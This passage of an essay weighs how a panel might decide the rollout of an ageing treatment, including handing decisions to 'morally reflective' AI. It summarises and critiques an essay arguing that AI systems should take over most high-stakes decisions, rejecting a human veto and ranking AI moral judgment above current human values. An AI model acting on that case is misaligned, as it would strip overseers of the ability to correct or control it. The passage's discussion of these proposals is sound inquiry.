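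Panels could not read the records for every question. If AI systems raised 1,000 questions of the same size each year, the reading alone would take 12 million hours, which is the working time of about 6,700 people at 1,800 hours a year. Organisers would have to choose which questions to send to panels, perhaps from short summaries, and a bad summary could make an important question look routine.

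Panellists who read everything would still rely on their own notes, but they could return to the record when something seemed missing. The extra months would help them most in understanding how production speed, the age of the population and the benefit to people over eighty interact.

In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl suggests using language models to organise philosophical debates so that people can orient themselves. This does not require the models to produce interesting philosophy of their own, which Noichl doubted the models then available could do. A map of the arguments about the ageing treatment would, like a summary, omit most of the detail. But a panellist who cares about losing the treatment could follow that branch of the map down to the original forecasts, which the ten pages do not allow. The panellist would still depend on that branch being in the map.

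Help from an assistant can also weaken the panellists' own judgment. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider the risk that people lose moral skills if machines give them moral advice. They argue that such advisers should inspire people to act morally instead of merely telling them what to do. The panel's assistant could show how other communities dealt with scarce medicines and ask the panellists what seems unfair to them. Organisers could also have panellists rule on some practice cases without the assistant and check whether they can still explain their choices.

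A year of study could make the panellists unlike the people they represent. They might accept a plan that most of the public would reject, either because they understand it better or because they have spent a year with experts who favour it. Organisers could recruit a second panel, train it with different teachers and compare the rulings. If the panels agree with each other but not with the public, someone still has to decide whether the public should accept a judgment it has not had time to reach itself. The study would also delay the decision, and people would die in the meantime.

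With more time and help, panellists could discover that they disagree about what very old people owe the young. They still might not settle their values, and they would still lack experiences that nobody has had, such as life at 130.

### Handing the decision to reflective AI

People could also let AI systems decide. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions once they meet strict conditions. These systems would study moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, rather than preserve today's human values.

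One reason is that AI systems could become more honest and compassionate than people, because designers can aim for virtue directly, whereas evolution was not aimed at it. AI systems could also become much better at difficult reasoning. During very rapid technological change, some decisions may be needed faster than any person could make them.

The essay gives most weight to moral error. Past societies accepted slavery, oppression and unnecessary wars, so it would be surprising if ours had made no terrible mistakes. The author thinks people may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and may one day neglect huge numbers of conscious digital minds. Good advice might not be enough, because people often do things they believe to be wrong and resist moral conclusions that seem strange.

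The stakes are very large on this view because moral theories can disagree about almost everything of value. Some hold that adding happy lives always makes the world better, while others hold that adding a life does good only if its welfare is above a certain level. A future that is ideal on one theory may be worth little on another, or even bad. The author guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world with no such guidance would have less than a tenth of that.

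Before a handover, there must be strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. They must be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and be unwilling to lock in their current values. They must first do well at less important work, such as running a company, and be far more intelligent than people before they make most decisions. If the handover comes early, the author wants a legal process for reversing it. Governments could require leading systems from several companies to agree on a plan, to prevent one group from seizing power through its own AI.

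The essay responds to concerns about losing democratic control by arguing that people already elect representatives and that most future beings may be digital minds, whom human rule would exclude. As a compromise, it suggests that people keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide how to use distant resources. It rejects a human veto over AI decisions, comparing it to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

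The chess comparison works because Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, but a panellist and an AI system may disagree about the goal. The author's answer is that if there are objective moral truths, people should follow them even where they conflict with what people now want. If there are none, AI systems should find a compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection.

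The second case again depends on a human standard that is hard to apply. Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct way to extend existing ethical values to new cases, and that different people might extend them differently even after reflection. If so, an AI system must imitate somebody's way of doing philosophy, and people have to decide whose.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. People would still need a way to tell which systems to trust. One proposal is a ladder in which philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of these systems grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people and AI systems being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog admits that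 the ladder might lead to several equally skilled systems with different conclusions.

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed that developers build AI systems that reason in different ways, see which do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust those systems on moral questions. The author considers this arguably the most promising plan, but accepts that good reasoning may lead to the wrong moral view if it starts from the wrong intuitions.

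Suppose two AI systems are equally good at mathematics and forecasting. One gives people not yet born the same weight as people alive today, and the other gives priority to the living. If longer lives meant fewer births, the two systems could recommend different plans for the ageing treatment. The panel could not use a forecasting test to decide which one to trust.

In a discussion on Forethought's website, the author agreed that developers should also test AI systems on moral questions where people are confident of the answer. A reader then asked how to decide which answers count as right. Carlsmith points out that no experiment in ethics could settle this. People can observe what others come to agree on, but that agreement might be mistaken.

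So choosing a trustworthy AI is itself a value question, and people would have to answer it from some description of how the candidates think. The proposal could still work, since people choose doctors without understanding medicine. A single choice of AI could also cover thousands of later questions, so it would deserve far more time than any one of them. Sunstein considers delegation sensible when there is a trustworthy delegate, but notes that deciding whether to delegate, and to whom, can be a heavy burden. People who delegate a decision can usually take it back, but with the panel, this would be useful only if they could tell when to do it.

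The choice is also unusually hard to make in advance, because a reflective AI is supposed to change its mind. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, discusses arguments that evolution shaped people's moral beliefs in ways that give little reason to think them true. Such arguments support drastic revisions to human values, and an AI that accepted one after the panel had approved it might change its own values just as drastically. If the argument is sound, the author might welcome the change. But the panel's values would then have little influence on the outcome beyond its decision to trust the AI's reflection.

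People can hand over less than the essay proposes. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a plan for a hurried transition in which AI systems do nearly all the work of managing the risks of advanced AI, including making strategic decisions. People would keep control of longer-run value questions, such as how to govern Earth, and could still correct the AI systems. The two kinds of decision will not be fully separate, because hurried strategic decisions can remove options before anyone has considered them.

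People may also have to hand over some moral judgment before they can decide at all. An AI that writes a summary for the panel has to judge which emotional examples would inform people and which would manipulate them. It cannot refer every such judgment to the panel, because explaining an example could itself manipulate them. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to extend human concepts, such as that of manipulation, to new cases in ways that people would endorse on reflection, even if people keep the larger decisions for themselves.

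### Dividing up the release plan

The panel does not have to treat every part of the ageing question the same way.

| Approach | Parts it could handle | Parts it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a procedure | Who gets the next course, who hears appeals, how authors write summaries | How much a shorter remaining life should count in someone's favour |
| Small trials | Tiredness, and how a lottery feels to those who lose | Pensions, jobs and life at 130 |
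| Caution | When to pause enrolment after an unexpected harm | How many deaths from delay are acceptable |
| More time and help | Interactions between production, age and benefit, and what "old" should mean | What very old people owe the young |
| Reflective AI | Urgent choices, such as where to send doses after a factory fails | Which AI's values should guide those choices |

The approaches also depend on each other. The panel could approve two regional trials on condition that no volunteer ever loses the treatment, and spend the same years studying the forecasts. It could let the system stop new enrolments immediately but require a vote to restart them. It could also require a new panel, with half its seats reserved for people who don't take the treatment, to review the release before it expands beyond 5% of the population.

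This plan still needs summaries, but each would cover less than the original ten pages, and a mistake in one would affect fewer people. The plan leaves open what people who live to 130 owe the young. A later panel will know more about that, but by then up to 5% of the population may depend on the treatment, so ending the release will be much harder than it would be today.
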